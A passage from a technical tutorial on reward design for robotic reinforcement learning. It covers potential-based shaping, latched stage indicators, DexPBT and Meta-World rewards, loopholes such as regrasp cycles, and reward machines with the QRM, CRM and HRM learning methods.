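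Shaping also solves the previous section's problem of the agent hovering forever. If the agent earns 1.0 per step for a placed cube and nothing else, and shaping adds a potential of 0.7 for hovering, then trying to place the cube beats holding it forever at any chance of success above zero, not just above 67%. The dip between letting go and landing remains, because the agent loses its accumulated potential when it opens the gripper.

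### What to do when the episode ends

When an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the discounted sum of shaping rewards. Suppose a collision ends the episode while the gripper is holding the cube, and the final potential is still 1. The agent keeps nearly all of the grasp reward, which it would otherwise have lost, and keeps more the sooner it crashes. The simplest safeguard is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, including success. The step that reaches success then subtracts the whole potential, which looks odd in a reward log but leaves the total correct.

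If the algorithm adds the estimated value of the last state when an episode reaches its time limit, as the Gymnasium tutorial mentioned earlier recommends, the potential should keep its normal value there. With shaping, that estimate already includes −Φ(s_T), which cancels the remaining term. If the algorithm treats the time limit as a true ending, the potential there should be zero.

For its long household activities, OmniGibson has a separate reward, which Stanford's *Tasks* describes as rewarding decreases in a potential, such as the distance to a goal. The description doesn't mention a discount factor. If the reward is the plain difference in potential, the rewards around a loop won't cancel exactly for an agent that discounts, which leaves a small remainder, as with the drop penalty.

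### Choosing a potential that helps

A potential that is zero everywhere also preserves the best policy, but it does not help the agent learn. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that a useful potential requires careful, task-specific design.

The ideal potential for each state is its optimal value, because the values left to learn are then all zero. Suppose a placed cube earns 1.0 per step with no time limit. The optimal value is then 100 for a placed cube, 97 for a cube released over the bin three steps before landing, 67 for a grasped cube 40 steps from the bin, and 45 for a starting position 80 steps away. A potential of 1 for a grasp would be too small next to these values to provide much guidance. With a potential of 67, the penalty for holding the cube still is 0.67 per step, which equals the value lost by a step of delay at that point.

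Designers rarely know these values, but they can estimate how much of the task remains. Ng and colleagues did this in a grid where an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. As Klassen describes it, their potential was

Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to travel directly to the goal. If t is 100, the potential starts at −90 and rises by 20 with each flag. The same formula could score the five stages of the cube task, although grasping and carrying don't take equally long.

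The guarantee concerns which policy is best, but training may still fail to find that policy. In the HEPO experiments, policies trained with the discounted change in a heuristic reward added to the task reward did little better than a random policy, though those heuristic rewards may have made poor potentials. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, however, got good results by rewarding improvements in a progress measure written by GPT-4o.

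### Paying each bonus only once

A designer can also give the grasp bonus only for the first grasp of an episode. The loop is then worth 1 however often the agent repeats it, and the task is still worth 5.25. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) combines a one-time bonus for bringing an object to its target position and angle with a smaller reward for every step on which the robot hand keeps it there.

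The same precaution applies when an algorithm chooses the bonuses. *Micro-Objective Learning* (2017) gives extra reward for states that often appear in successful attempts. Rewarding every visit would encourage the agent to keep returning to these states. Counting every visit when choosing the states would also make some look important only because a successful attempt happened to loop through them.

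A once-only bonus isn't Markovian unless the state records which bonuses the agent has already received. With several objects, that record must also distinguish between them. If the task is to put two cubes in the bin, a single once-only bonus gives no credit for the second cube, while a bonus for every placement rewards taking the first cube out and putting it back. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a separate chain of progress for each required object. In a text-based task with two pillows, its agent placed the first and went back for the second, finishing in 13 actions. An agent trained with another method kept trying to pick up the first pillow from a table where it wasn't, until its 50 actions ran out. In other episodes, the first agent still picked up objects it had already placed, despite the separate records.

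## Remembering progress or recomputing it at every step

A bonus that the agent can earn only once requires a record of what has already happened. For the rest of a staged reward, the program can either recompute each indicator and distance from the current state or carry earlier results forward.

The program checks a recomputed indicator's condition at every step and turns the indicator off when the condition fails. A latched indicator stays on for the rest of the attempt once its condition has held. For distances, the equivalent of a latched indicator is the best-so-far distance, the smallest value since the attempt began, which never increases.

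### One attempt with a slip

In this example, the arm drops the cube once on the way to the bin. It grasps the cube at step 20, has lifted it by step 30, drops it at step 40 and grasps it again at step 50. By step 60 it has lifted the cube back to where it slipped. The arm reaches the bin at step 90 and opens the gripper at step 100, and the cube lands at step 103. The distances are horizontal, from the cube to the middle of the bin.

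| Step | Situation | Grasp, recomputed | Grasp, latched | Lift, recomputed | Lift, latched | Distance | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gripper closes on the cube | on | on | off | off | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| 30 | Cube is in the air | on | on | on | on | 35 cm | 35 cm |
| 39 | Last step before the slip | on | on | on | on | 25 cm | 25 cm |
| 45 | Cube lies loose on the table | off | **on** | off | **on** | 30 cm | **25 cm** |
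| 50 | Gripper closes on it again | on | on | off | **on** | 30 cm | **25 cm** |
| 60 | Cube is back where it slipped | on | on | on | on | 25 cm | 25 cm |
| 90 | Cube is over the bin | on | on | on | on | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 103 | Cube lies in the bin | off | **on** | off | **on** | 0 cm | 0 cm |

The next table shows the undiscounted reward for this attempt from the first grasp onwards. As in the previous section, the entry bonuses are 1 for a grasp, 1 for a lift and 5 for placing the cube. The per-step rewards are the stage ceilings from 0.35 to 1.0, with 0.1 for a gripper near a loose cube and nothing for the fall into the bin unless a latch is on. The distance rewards are 0.1 per centimetre.

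| Way of paying | Before the slip | Cube loose | Second grasp and lift | Carry and place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry bonus, recomputed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Entry bonus, latched | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Per step, recomputed | 8.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 120.0 | 133.0 |
| Per step, latched | 8.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 122.1 | 140.6 |
| Decrease in distance | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| New best distance | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

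With recomputed entry bonuses, the slip raises the total from 7 to 9, which is how a reward cycle begins. Latching removes that gain. With per-step rewards, the recomputed version gives 4.5 over the 20 steps from the slip to the second lift, compared with 10 for holding the cube in the air. The latched version gives 10 in both cases, so the slip only delays the agent.

The two distance rewards give the same total but treat the slip differently. A reward for the plain decrease subtracts 0.5 when the cube rolls away and adds it back when the arm brings the cube back. A reward for new best distances subtracts nothing, so if the attempt had ended with the cube loose on the table, the agent would have kept 1.5 instead of 1.0. *Galactic* (2023), which trains simulated robots to tidy a home, rewards the plain decrease in the hand's distance from the object and the object's distance from its goal.

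Latching per-step rewards also removes two causes of stalling. Once the cube has been over the bin, the agent earns at least 0.7 per step, so the reward doesn't dip while the cube falls. A failed attempt at placing no longer reduces the reward, so the success rate needed to justify an attempt drops from 67% to zero. But the agent also keeps earning 0.7 after dropping the cube on the floor, which leaves the extra 0.3 per step for a placed cube as the only incentive to place it carefully.

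A reward can credit finished stages without latching them. The stacking reward in *Learning Transferable Motor Skills with Hierarchical Latent Mixture Policies* recomputes at each step which stages to credit. With the five stages of the cube example, a perfectly lifted cube would earn 3/5 = 0.6. If the cube then slipped, only the reach stage would count, and the reward would fall to 0.2.

### DexPBT: paying only for new progress

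Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) combined a latched indicator with best-so-far distances in *DexPBT*. In three separate tasks, they trained a simulated arm with a four-fingered hand to hold a box at a given place, throw it into a container, and bring it to a series of positions and orientations. The boxes had sides of 3 to 30 cm. Each target counts as a separate attempt, and a drop or timeout fails the attempt and ends the episode.

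The reward at each step is

R = reach + pick + target − speed penalty

with

reach = a₁ · max(d_closest − d, 0)

pick = (1 − picked) · a₂ · h + pick bonus

target = picked · a₃ · max(D_closest − D, 0) + success bonus

Here d is the distance from the hand to the object, and D is the distance from the object to its target. If orientation matters, D is instead the largest distance between any of four marked points on the object and that point's target position. The two closest distances are the smallest values of d and D so far in the attempt. Each new minimum replaces the old one, so the robot is never rewarded twice for the same progress.

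When the object first rises more than 15 cm above the table, the flag "picked" changes from 0 to 1 and the agent receives the pick bonus. The agent receives the success bonus when the object reaches its target, and the speed penalty discourages fast joint movements.

The table applies the initial weights to a simple attempt, with distances in metres. The hand starts 30 cm from the object, lifts it steadily to 15 cm in ten steps, then carries it the remaining 40 cm to its target.

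| Part of the reward | Weight or bonus | Total in this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Hand approaches the object | 50 per metre of new progress | 15 |
| Height before the flag is on | 20 per metre at every step | about 15 |
| Object rises above 15 cm | 300 | 300 |
| Object approaches its target | 200 per metre of new progress | 80 |
| Object reaches its target | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Petrenko and colleagues give two main reasons for this design. The first is that only one major reward component guides the robot at a time, which makes the weights easier to tune. If the height and target rewards applied together, the agent might slide the object along the table to the edge nearest the target, then avoid lifting it because it could drop it. With the flag, sliding the object before the first lift earns no reward and reduces the reward available later, because the closest distance is tracked from the start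 of the attempt.

Their second reason is to discourage stalling. The starting distance caps the total an agent can earn from each distance reward, so hovering near the target without reaching it earns nothing more. In the cube example, a gripper that holds the cube still over the bin would stop earning reward under the same rule.

The flag depends only on height, so it is subject to the errors described earlier for height tests, such as counting a box that the hand has only flicked into the air.

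The reward alone did not solve the hardest tasks. Petrenko and colleagues also used population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel, replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, and randomly alters settings, including the five reward weights. It ranks agents by how precisely and how often they reach their targets, so an agent can't improve its rank merely by receiving larger rewards. On the one-armed reorientation task, none of eight ordinary training runs reached the required precision of 1 cm. With a population of 32, the best agent achieved more than 42 successes in a row, out of a possible 50. These experiments did not test a version of the reward without memory, so they don't show how much the flag and the closest distances contributed.

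For some reorientations, the best agent from that population put the object back on the table, turned it there and picked it up again, which was slower but less likely to end in a drop. This behavior suits a latched reward, whereas a reward based on current height would have been lower at every step the object spent on the table.

### The height payment below 15 cm

One term in this reward function does reward the agent for staying in place. Until the flag turns on, the agent earns 20·h at every step, so holding the object just under 15 cm earns almost 3 per step. With the discount factor of 0.99, holding it there forever is worth just under 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300, the size of the bonus for crossing 15 cm.

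Let V be the discounted value, at the moment of crossing, of everything the agent earns afterwards. If the agent waits just below the line for n steps and then crosses it, the total is

300 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.99ⁿ · (300 + V) = 300 + 0.99ⁿ · V

The rewards for waiting exactly offset the loss from receiving the bonus later. Waiting also delays V, so it lowers the total reward whenever V is positive. The time limit on each attempt makes waiting indefinitely even worse, because the rewards for waiting stop when time runs out.

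The balance depends on the weights. In general, waiting forever just below the line beats crossing it when

a₂ · 0.15/(1 − γ) > pick bonus + V

| Settings | Waiting forever | Pick bonus | Waiting wins if V is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| No pick bonus | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Height weight doubled to 40 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Discount factor of 0.995 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
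| Weights after population-based training | 296 | 414 | never for positive V |

Suppose an early policy needs 50 steps to bring the object to a target 40 cm away and succeeds in one attempt out of five. If we ignore later targets, V is at most about 200, or 240 with the higher discount factor. In the second, third and fourth rows, that policy would get more reward by waiting below the line. The last row uses the final settings of the best agent in a two-armed reorientation experiment. The agent's height weight rose only from 20 to 22.1, while its pick bonus rose from 300 to 414.4, which made waiting less attractive.

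A designer could avoid the calculation by rewarding increases in the maximum height reached so far instead of the current height. At 20 per metre, however, the whole lift would then yield a reward of only 3, so the weight would have to be higher for the term to provide much guidance.

### Identical scenes with different values

Memory in the reward creates a problem for an agent that can't observe that memory. Suppose the gripper is about to close on the cube, and the latched bonuses for grasping, lifting and placing are 1, 1 and 5. If this is the first grasp of the attempt, completing the task is worth 5.25 from the moment of the grasp, as in the previous section. If the arm has already lifted the cube and dropped it, the first two bonuses have already been given, and the same movements are worth only 5 · 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 3.34.

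The positions and speeds of everything in the scene may be identical in the two cases, and a network that estimates the value from them would then produce the same estimate for both. If both cases are equally common, the best estimate is 4.30, which is off by 0.95 each time. During training, a good grasp then appears worse than expected in one case and better than expected in the other.

The most rewarding next move can differ too. When DexPBT's hand surrounds an object on the table and the flag is off, raising the object earns reward but dragging it towards the target doesn't. When the flag is on, dragging the object closer to the target than it has been before earns reward immediately.

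Petrenko and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the flag and both closest distances to the policy and to the critic, the network that estimates values. These make up three of the 110 inputs with one arm, or three of 192 with two. Both networks also have internal memory, so they could in principle learn to infer the flag from earlier inputs, but the explicit numbers make this unnecessary.

On a real robot, many of these inputs may be unavailable. Petrenko and colleagues suggest giving the critic all of them during training and the policy only what a vision system could supply. That would fix the value estimates, since only the critic makes them. If the policy needs the flag, however, the robot would still have to run a program that keeps it up to date, and a single false detection could leave the flag on for the rest of the attempt.

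The original reward in Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, led the gripper through six steps: move above the object and open, go down, close, rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal, and go down again. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues explain in *Meta-World+* (2025) that the program stored a hidden record of when the closing step had occurred, so that the reward would keep the gripper closed afterwards.

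The 39 numbers the agent receives in Meta-World include no record of past progress. They describe the gripper and up to two objects at the current and previous steps, plus the goal's position. The gripper's opening provides a clue, but the agent can't tell from two consecutive steps whether a gripper that is now open closed on the object 50 steps ago.

For the second version, the designers wrote a mostly separate reward for each task and decided that none should depend on earlier states or hidden variables. Instead of a record that a grasp has happened, these rewards use information about the present, such as whether the gripper holds the object. McLean and colleagues trained several algorithms on both versions. These are the success rates of three of them when one agent had to learn many tasks:

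| Algorithm | 10 tasks, first reward | 10 tasks, second reward | 50 tasks, first reward | 50 tasks, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the highest reward per step on the pick-and-place task also fell from about 1,200 to 10. McLean and colleagues think the improvement came from making reward scales more similar across tasks. Users can still train on the version with the hidden record through a setting documented in Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*.

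Removing the memory doesn't guarantee that the agent sees everything the reward uses. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which trains a network to predict rewards, found that Meta-World's standard observations were not enough to calculate its default reward. The missing values included the positions of the gripper's pads and the starting positions of the gripper and the object. Unlike a latch, a starting position never changes during an episode, but the same scene can still earn different rewards in episodes with different starting positions. In the experiment, the reward network received the missing values but the policy did not.

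### Dropping the object after a latch

A latched grasp indicator turns on when the gripper first holds the object and stays on even if the object later falls to the floor. If the hover reward is gated on this indicator, one grasp unlocks the reward for the rest of the attempt. The agent can then put the object down and bat it over the bin to earn the reward.

The same loophole exists in DexPBT, but exploiting it yields little reward. Suppose the target is 40 cm to the side of the object and 30 cm above the table. The agent lifts the object 15 cm straight up to turn on the flag, which leaves the object 42.7 cm from the target. The agent can then set the object down and slide it until it is directly under the target, 30 cm away. This progress earns about 25, compared with 1,000 for success.

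A short condition in a reward formula can leave this choice unclear. Safety-Gymnasium describes the reward for its *freight franka pick and place* task as 2 per step when the object is higher than 0.26, plus 3 · (1.3 − distance to target) "if object is picked". When the object is half a unit from the target, the two terms add up to 4.4 per step. If "picked" depends on the object's current height, the agent loses all of this when it drops the object. If "picked" means the object was lifted at some earlier step, the agent still earns about 2.4 per step with the object on the floor.

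The problem is larger when a latch decides which skill the reward is for. *Habitat 2.0* (2021), a simulator for household robots, trained one policy for a whole tidying task using a fixed sequence of skills. The reward came from the first skill until that skill ended, then from the second, and so on. As described, the rule never returns to an earlier skill. If the robot picks up an object and drops it on the way to the next room, it can still earn reward for driving there. The policy's inputs were camera images, the task description and the robot's own joint state, so they didn't include the current place in the skill sequence either.

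*Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) trained a similar single policy but inferred the current subtask at every time step from perfect knowledge of the scene, so the reward can switch back to picking if the robot drops the object. This policy did much better than the one from *Habitat 2.0*, though the training also differed in other ways. For example, collisions no longer reduced the reward or ended the episode.

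Designers who want to keep a latch can handle drops in several ways. The simplest is to end the episode, as DexPBT does, so that the latch can't stay set after the object has fallen. Ending the episode also hides a weakness of best-so-far rewards. If a DexPBT episode continued after a drop, the hand would already have used up its reward for approaching the object, and the flag would have switched off the reward for height. The agent would have to recover without guidance, earning nothing until it had brought the object closer to its target than before the drop.

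If every step carries a penalty, a robot can also benefit from ending the attempt early. *Habitat 3.0* (2023) trains its picking skill with a penalty of 0.005 per step, a reward of 2 for success, and a penalty of 0.5 for dropping the object or picking up the wrong one, either of which ends the episode. Ignoring the rewards for movement, a robot with no hope of succeeding would lose 6.25 over the full 1,250 steps without discounting, so it would lose less by grabbing the wrong object early. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of step penalties adds up to exactly 0.5, and the advantage disappears. The actual policy reached 90% success after about 100 million training steps.

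A second approach is to clear the latch after a drop, which lets the agent practise recovering but can bring back reward cycles. If DexPBT cleared its flag and let the episode continue, each new lift would earn another 300. At one lift every 20 steps, the loop would be worth about 1,650, more than reaching one target. Resetting the closest distance to the target as well would create another loop. A best-so-far reward doesn't penalise moving away from the target, so the agent could carry the object away, drop it to reset the record, and be rewarded again for bringing it back. The designer can avoid both loops by clearing the flag but keeping separate, permanent records of the bonuses already given and the closest distances.

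The third approach gives the reward only when the latch is on and the gripper currently holds the object. Dropping the object then stops the reward, and regrasping it brings no second bonus. The stage-count reward for the jumping humanoid had a similar condition. ManiSkill's PickCube reward tests the current grasp without a latch. At 10 cm from the goal, its term for approaching the goal is 0.54 before scaling, and it falls to zero when the gripper loses the cube.

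Requiring a current grasp, like the unbroken-chain rule, causes problems whenever the task includes letting go. In DexPBT's throwing task, a reward with this requirement would give nothing for the object's flight towards the container. The published reward, which lacks the requirement, covers holding, throwing and turning with almost no changes.

Flicker in the grasp test also complicates rewards based on best-so-far distances. Suppose the cube moves 1 cm closer to the bin on a step when the test briefly fails. If the program updates the closest distance anyway, the agent never receives the reward for that centimetre. Updating it only when the test is true gives the agent the reward one step later, but also rewards distance covered without a grasp, such as a push followed by a new grasp. Treating the grasp as lost only after the test has failed for a short time avoids most of the problem.

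Another option is to restrict where the robot can drop the object. *Galactic* allows the drop action only when the robot's hand is inside a cylinder around the goal, 15 cm wide and 30 cm high. The rule was meant to speed up training, but it also prevents the robot from dropping the object to collect the pickup reward again. This works in a simulator where letting go is a separate command, but it would not prevent a cube from slipping out of a real gripper.

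AI Habitat's *habitat.tasks.rearrange.multi task.pddl sensors* describes a metric in Habitat's current software that reports whether the agent completed a given stage at any point in the episode, so a later drop doesn't undo it. It also lists a one-off subgoal reward for completing a stage goal. The description doesn't specify whether completing the same goal again earns another reward, which would allow a reward cycle.

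A related reward in the same software depends on distances to the object and its goal. According to AI Habitat's *habitat.tasks.rearrange.multi_task.pddl_sensors.MoveObjectsReward class*, it switches to the next target object when the agent finishes a stage. If there are two cubes to put away, the agent can therefore earn reward for approaching either one in the same scene, depending on which is the current target. The agent needs to receive the current target as an input or be able to infer it from which cube is already in place.

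## Writing the stage logic as a finite-state machine

Latches, records of bonuses already given and pointers to the current target are all memory inside the reward, and a finite-state machine puts them in one place. It has a limited number of states with transitions between them, and it is always in exactly one of them. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version for rewards called the reward machine, which changes state in response to events in the task and outputs the reward.

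### The definition

A reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a start state u₀
- a set of named events, each of which is true or false at every step
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that are true
- a reward function δᵣ, which determines the reward for the step

A labelling function L connects the machine to the robot. It looks at the environment's state s, the action a and the next state s′, and returns the set of events that are true. In the cube example, L would consist of the stage tests. Each step then runs as follows:

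1. The robot acts, and the environment moves from s to s′.
2. The labelling function returns the events L(s, a, s′).
3. The machine moves from u to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)).
4. The agent receives the reward.

In a simple reward machine, the reward is a fixed number for each combination of machine state and events. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a broader definition, in which each machine state outputs a reward function that can depend on distances and speeds. A cube machine could reward closeness to the cube before the grasp and height afterwards, which amounts to a current-stage reward with a memory. The 2018 definition attached these functions to the transitions instead of the states, but both forms can express the same rewards.

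Many later papers use only fixed numbers as rewards. *RM-VLM* (2026), for example, assigns one number to each transition between states. It also allows an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure, and the episode ends when the machine reaches either.

### The cube task as a transition table

Take the entry bonuses from earlier: 1 for a grasp, 1 for a lift and 5 for placing the cube. The machine needs five events:

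- grasp: the grasp test is true
- lift: the grasp and lift tests are both true
- set-down: the grasp test is true and the lift test is false
- drop: the grasp test is false and the cube touches the table, or the floor outside the bin
- place: the place test is true

The table gives two machines with the same states, but only one has backward edges, which lead to an earlier state. Any combination missing from the table leaves the machine in its current state and gives no reward.

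| Machine state | Event | With backward edges | Without backward edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: start | grasp | go to 1, reward 1 | go to 1, reward 1 |
| 1: grasped | lift | go to 2, reward 1 | go to 2, reward 1 |
| 1: grasped | drop | **go to 0**, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| 2: lifted | set-down | **go to 1**, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| 2: lifted | drop | **go to 0**, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
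| 2: lifted | place | go to 3, reward 5 | go to 3, reward 5 |

In the attempt with a slip from the previous section, the two machines behave like this:

| Step | What happens | State and reward, with backward edges | State and reward, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gripper closes on the cube | 1, reward 1 | 1, reward 1 |
| 30 | Cube is in the air | 2, reward 1 | 2, reward 1 |
| by 45 | Cube slips and hits the table | 0, reward 0 | 2, reward 0 |
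| 50 | Gripper closes on it again | 1, reward 1 | 2, reward 0 |
| by 60 | Cube is in the air again | 2, reward 1 | 2, reward 0 |
| 103 | Cube lies in the bin | 3, reward 5 | 3, reward 5 |
| | **Total** | **9** | **7** |

These are the totals for recomputed and latched entry bonuses. A machine with backward edges tracks the current situation, as recomputed indicators do, while one without them can never return to an earlier stage, as with latched indicators.

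A designer can also use the table to find reward cycles before training, by adding up the rewards around every closed path. With backward edges, going from 0 to 1 and back earns 1, going from 1 to 2 and back earns 1, and going from 0 through 1 and 2 back to 0 earns 2. Without backward edges, the only closed path is staying put, which earns nothing. The check doesn't show how fast a robot could run a loop, or whether it could run it at all.

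To write out the events, the designer has to distinguish a release from a drop. While the cube falls into the bin, neither "drop" nor "place" is true, so both machines stay in state 2. If the reward also included a fixed amount for each step in that state, it would not dip during the fall.

The machine can also distinguish a carried cube from a pushed one, which the five stage tests could not. A cube that the arm pushes over the table's edge ends up where a carried cube would, but the machine is still in state 0, where "place" has no effect. The machine without backward edges still accepts a cube that the arm lifts once, drops and then pushes in.

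If the stage should fall back after a drop but no bonus should ever be given twice, the machine must record both the current stage and the highest stage reached so far. Six combinations of the two are possible before the cube is placed, and the placed state brings the total to seven.

### Why the reward becomes Markovian

The latched bonuses made the reward non-Markovian, because identical scenes could have different values. A reward machine fixes this if the policy and the value estimate depend on the pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's.

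The proof takes a few lines. Let h be everything that happened before the current step. The environment is Markovian, so the probability of the next state s′ is p(s′ | s, a), whatever h was. The machine's next state and the reward then follow from

u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and r = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

and neither formula contains h. Therefore

P(s′, u′ | h, s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

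The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair, the action and chance, so the pairs have the Markov property. If the machine outputs whole reward functions, r depends on u, s, a and s′, and the same argument holds. The rewards in each attempt are the same under either description, so a policy that is optimal for the pairs is optimal for the original task.

When the gripper is about to close on the cube, the value estimate can now be 5.25 in machine state 0 and 3.34 in machine state 2, instead of 4.30 in both. This works only if the agent receives the machine state. In the original Meta-World reward, the record was hidden from the agent.

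### What a finite machine can and can't record

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't express every non-Markovian reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that it can express a reward if the history affects that reward only through which patterns in a finite set the history matches. These patterns are regular expressions, such as "a grasp, then anything, then a lift".

A finite-state machine cannot count without limit. If the reward for each grasp equalled the number of grasps so far, every count would need its own state. Limiting the count makes the machine possible but large. For instance, requiring the gripper to stay off an object for 50 steps in a row takes a chain of about 50 states.

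DexPBT's "picked" flag needs only two states, but its best-so-far distances are similarly hard to represent in a finite-state machine because they can take any value in a continuous range. A designer could round each distance to whole centimetres, which would take about 40 states for a 40 cm carry, or store it outside the machine, as DexPBT does.

### When the stage is already visible

A machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward, because that state can output the reward function. Extra machine states add no expressive power if the current environment state determines the stage. They may still help the agent learn, as the manipulation experiments below show.

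The cube machine with backward edges is almost such a case. An unheld cube on the table means state 0, a cube held near the table means state 1, and a cube held higher means state 2. Memory matters only for a falling cube and for a cube in the bin, which the arm may have carried or pushed there.

Memory becomes necessary when the present scene hides something relevant. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, put an item in and close it, and sees the scene through a camera. A closed drawer with the item inside looks the same as an empty one. This machine keeps them apart:

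| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: drawer closed, item not inside | drawer opens | 1 | 0 |
| 1: drawer open, item not inside | item goes in | 2 | 0 |
| 1: drawer open, item not inside | drawer closes | 0 | 0 |
| 2: drawer open, item inside | item comes out | 1 | 0 |
| 2: drawer open, item inside | drawer closes | 3: finished | 1 |

In a simulator that tracks the item's position, the reward doesn't need this memory, because the program can check whether the item is inside a closed drawer. A policy that works from images may still need the machine state.

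The drawer problem therefore differs from that of the latched bonuses, where even the complete physical state doesn't determine the reward. *DeepDFA* (2026) also distinguishes rewards that depend on history from environments whose next state depends on history. Tracking the machine state resolves the reward's dependence on history.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), adding an error-free machine state to the agent's observation makes the environment Markovian. The same isn't guaranteed for every robot that observes through a camera. For example, the drawer machine records where the item is, but not the speed of an object moving behind the gripper.

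### One value function for each machine state

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to add its state to the agent's inputs and run an ordinary algorithm. This ignores the machine's transition table, which is useful information that the designer knows in full and can give to the algorithm.

The 2018 paper does this with Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). Ordinary Q-learning learns an estimate q(s, a) of the optimal value Q*(s, a) from the section on entry bonuses. QRM keeps a separate estimate qᵤ for each machine state u. After the robot moves from s to s′, the algorithm goes through all the machine states, not just the current one:

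1. It looks up which state u′ the machine would have moved to from u, and what reward r it would have given.
2. It moves qᵤ(s, a) towards r + γ · max over a′ of qᵤ′(s′, a′).

The target uses the estimate for u′ because that estimate would choose the next action. One physical step thus trains every stage's estimate.

### Relabelling each experience

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), from the 2020 paper, applies the same idea to a single value function that takes u as an input. After each step, it stores one copy of the experience for every machine state, each with the next state and reward that the machine would have produced.

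Suppose the arm has never grasped the cube and accidentally knocks it into the bin. For the machine without backward edges, CRM stores three experiences:

| Assumed machine state | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0: start (what really happened) | 0 | 0 |
| 1: grasped | 1 | 0 |
| 2: lifted | 3 | 5 |

Before it has ever lifted the cube, the agent learns that knocking the cube into the bin earns no reward at the start of an attempt but would earn 5 after a lift.

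Relabelling doesn't distort the data, because the physical outcome s′ still occurs with its true probability. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to show that CRM with a table of values converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The guarantee doesn't hold with neural networks. The method also needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from experience its current policy would not have produced.

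The third row of the table would be useless with the backward-edge machine, because a loose cube on the tabletop always means state 0 in that machine, so the agent never encounters that scene in state 2. Camacho, Varley and colleagues make the general point in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* that relabelling helps most in non-Markovian tasks, where the same scene can occur in several machine states.

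In one task from the 2020 experiments, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With CRM, it completed nine laps on average. The ordinary algorithm, given only the machine state, did no better than random even after 30 million steps. The relabelled steps were informative because the runner often reached one point while trying to reach the other.

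In the other task, the runner had to pass a series of points and earned its main reward only at the last one, much like a robot that is rewarded only for placing the cube. CRM helped in only some runs, because relabelling rarely produced a reward the agent hadn't already found.

Relabelling also increases computing time. In a simulated world of moving balls, training on one task took 3.4 hours with CRM and 3.1 without it. Training on ten tasks at once took 23.4 hours instead of 3.1, because CRM copied each step for every machine state of every task.

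### A separate skill for each arrow

A third method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), trains a small policy for each transition in the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Each small policy earns a bonus for triggering its transition. HRM did best when the runner had to pass a series of points, reaching the end in under 90 steps.

HRM's weakness is that each small policy is trained to finish its own stage as fast as possible, regardless of what comes next. In the back-and-forth task, the HRM runner reached each point at full speed and overshot, completing about six laps compared with nine for CRM. A cube-grasping policy trained this way might use the quickest grip even if that made placing the cube harder, which is the problem Popov and colleagues had with Lego bricks.

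### Shaping computed on the machine

The transition table can also supply the potential for potential-based shaping. Because (s, u) is a Markovian state, the guarantee from the section on entry bonuses covers a potential that depends on u. Camacho and colleagues use

Φ(u) = γ^dist(u)

where dist(u) is the smallest number of arrows between u and the goal. The reward is γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), with no separate payment for success. The potential is 1 at the goal, and the episode ends there. An attempt that succeeds after n steps therefore has a discounted total of γⁿ − Φ(u₀), while one that never succeeds tends towards −Φ(u₀). The earlier advice was to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Here the leftover potential at the goal deliberately serves as the success reward.

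This formula suits robots that cross one arrow with each action. In the cube example, a stage takes many steps, so counting arrows gives nearly equal potentials. A designer could instead count the estimated steps to the goal, such as 80 from the start, 40 from the grasp and 30 from the lift. The table compares the two for a discount factor of 0.99:

| Event | Reward when counting arrows | Reward when counting estimated steps |
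|---|---|---|
| Gripper closes on the cube | 0 | 0.215 |
| Gripper holds the lifted cube still for one step | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Lifted cube drops to the table | −0.029 | −0.297 |

Dropping the cube lowers the total reward by about as much as holding it still for three steps if the potential counts arrows, and by as much as holding it still for 40 steps if the potential counts estimated steps. Neither version guides the gripper within a stage, because the potential changes only when the machine changes state.

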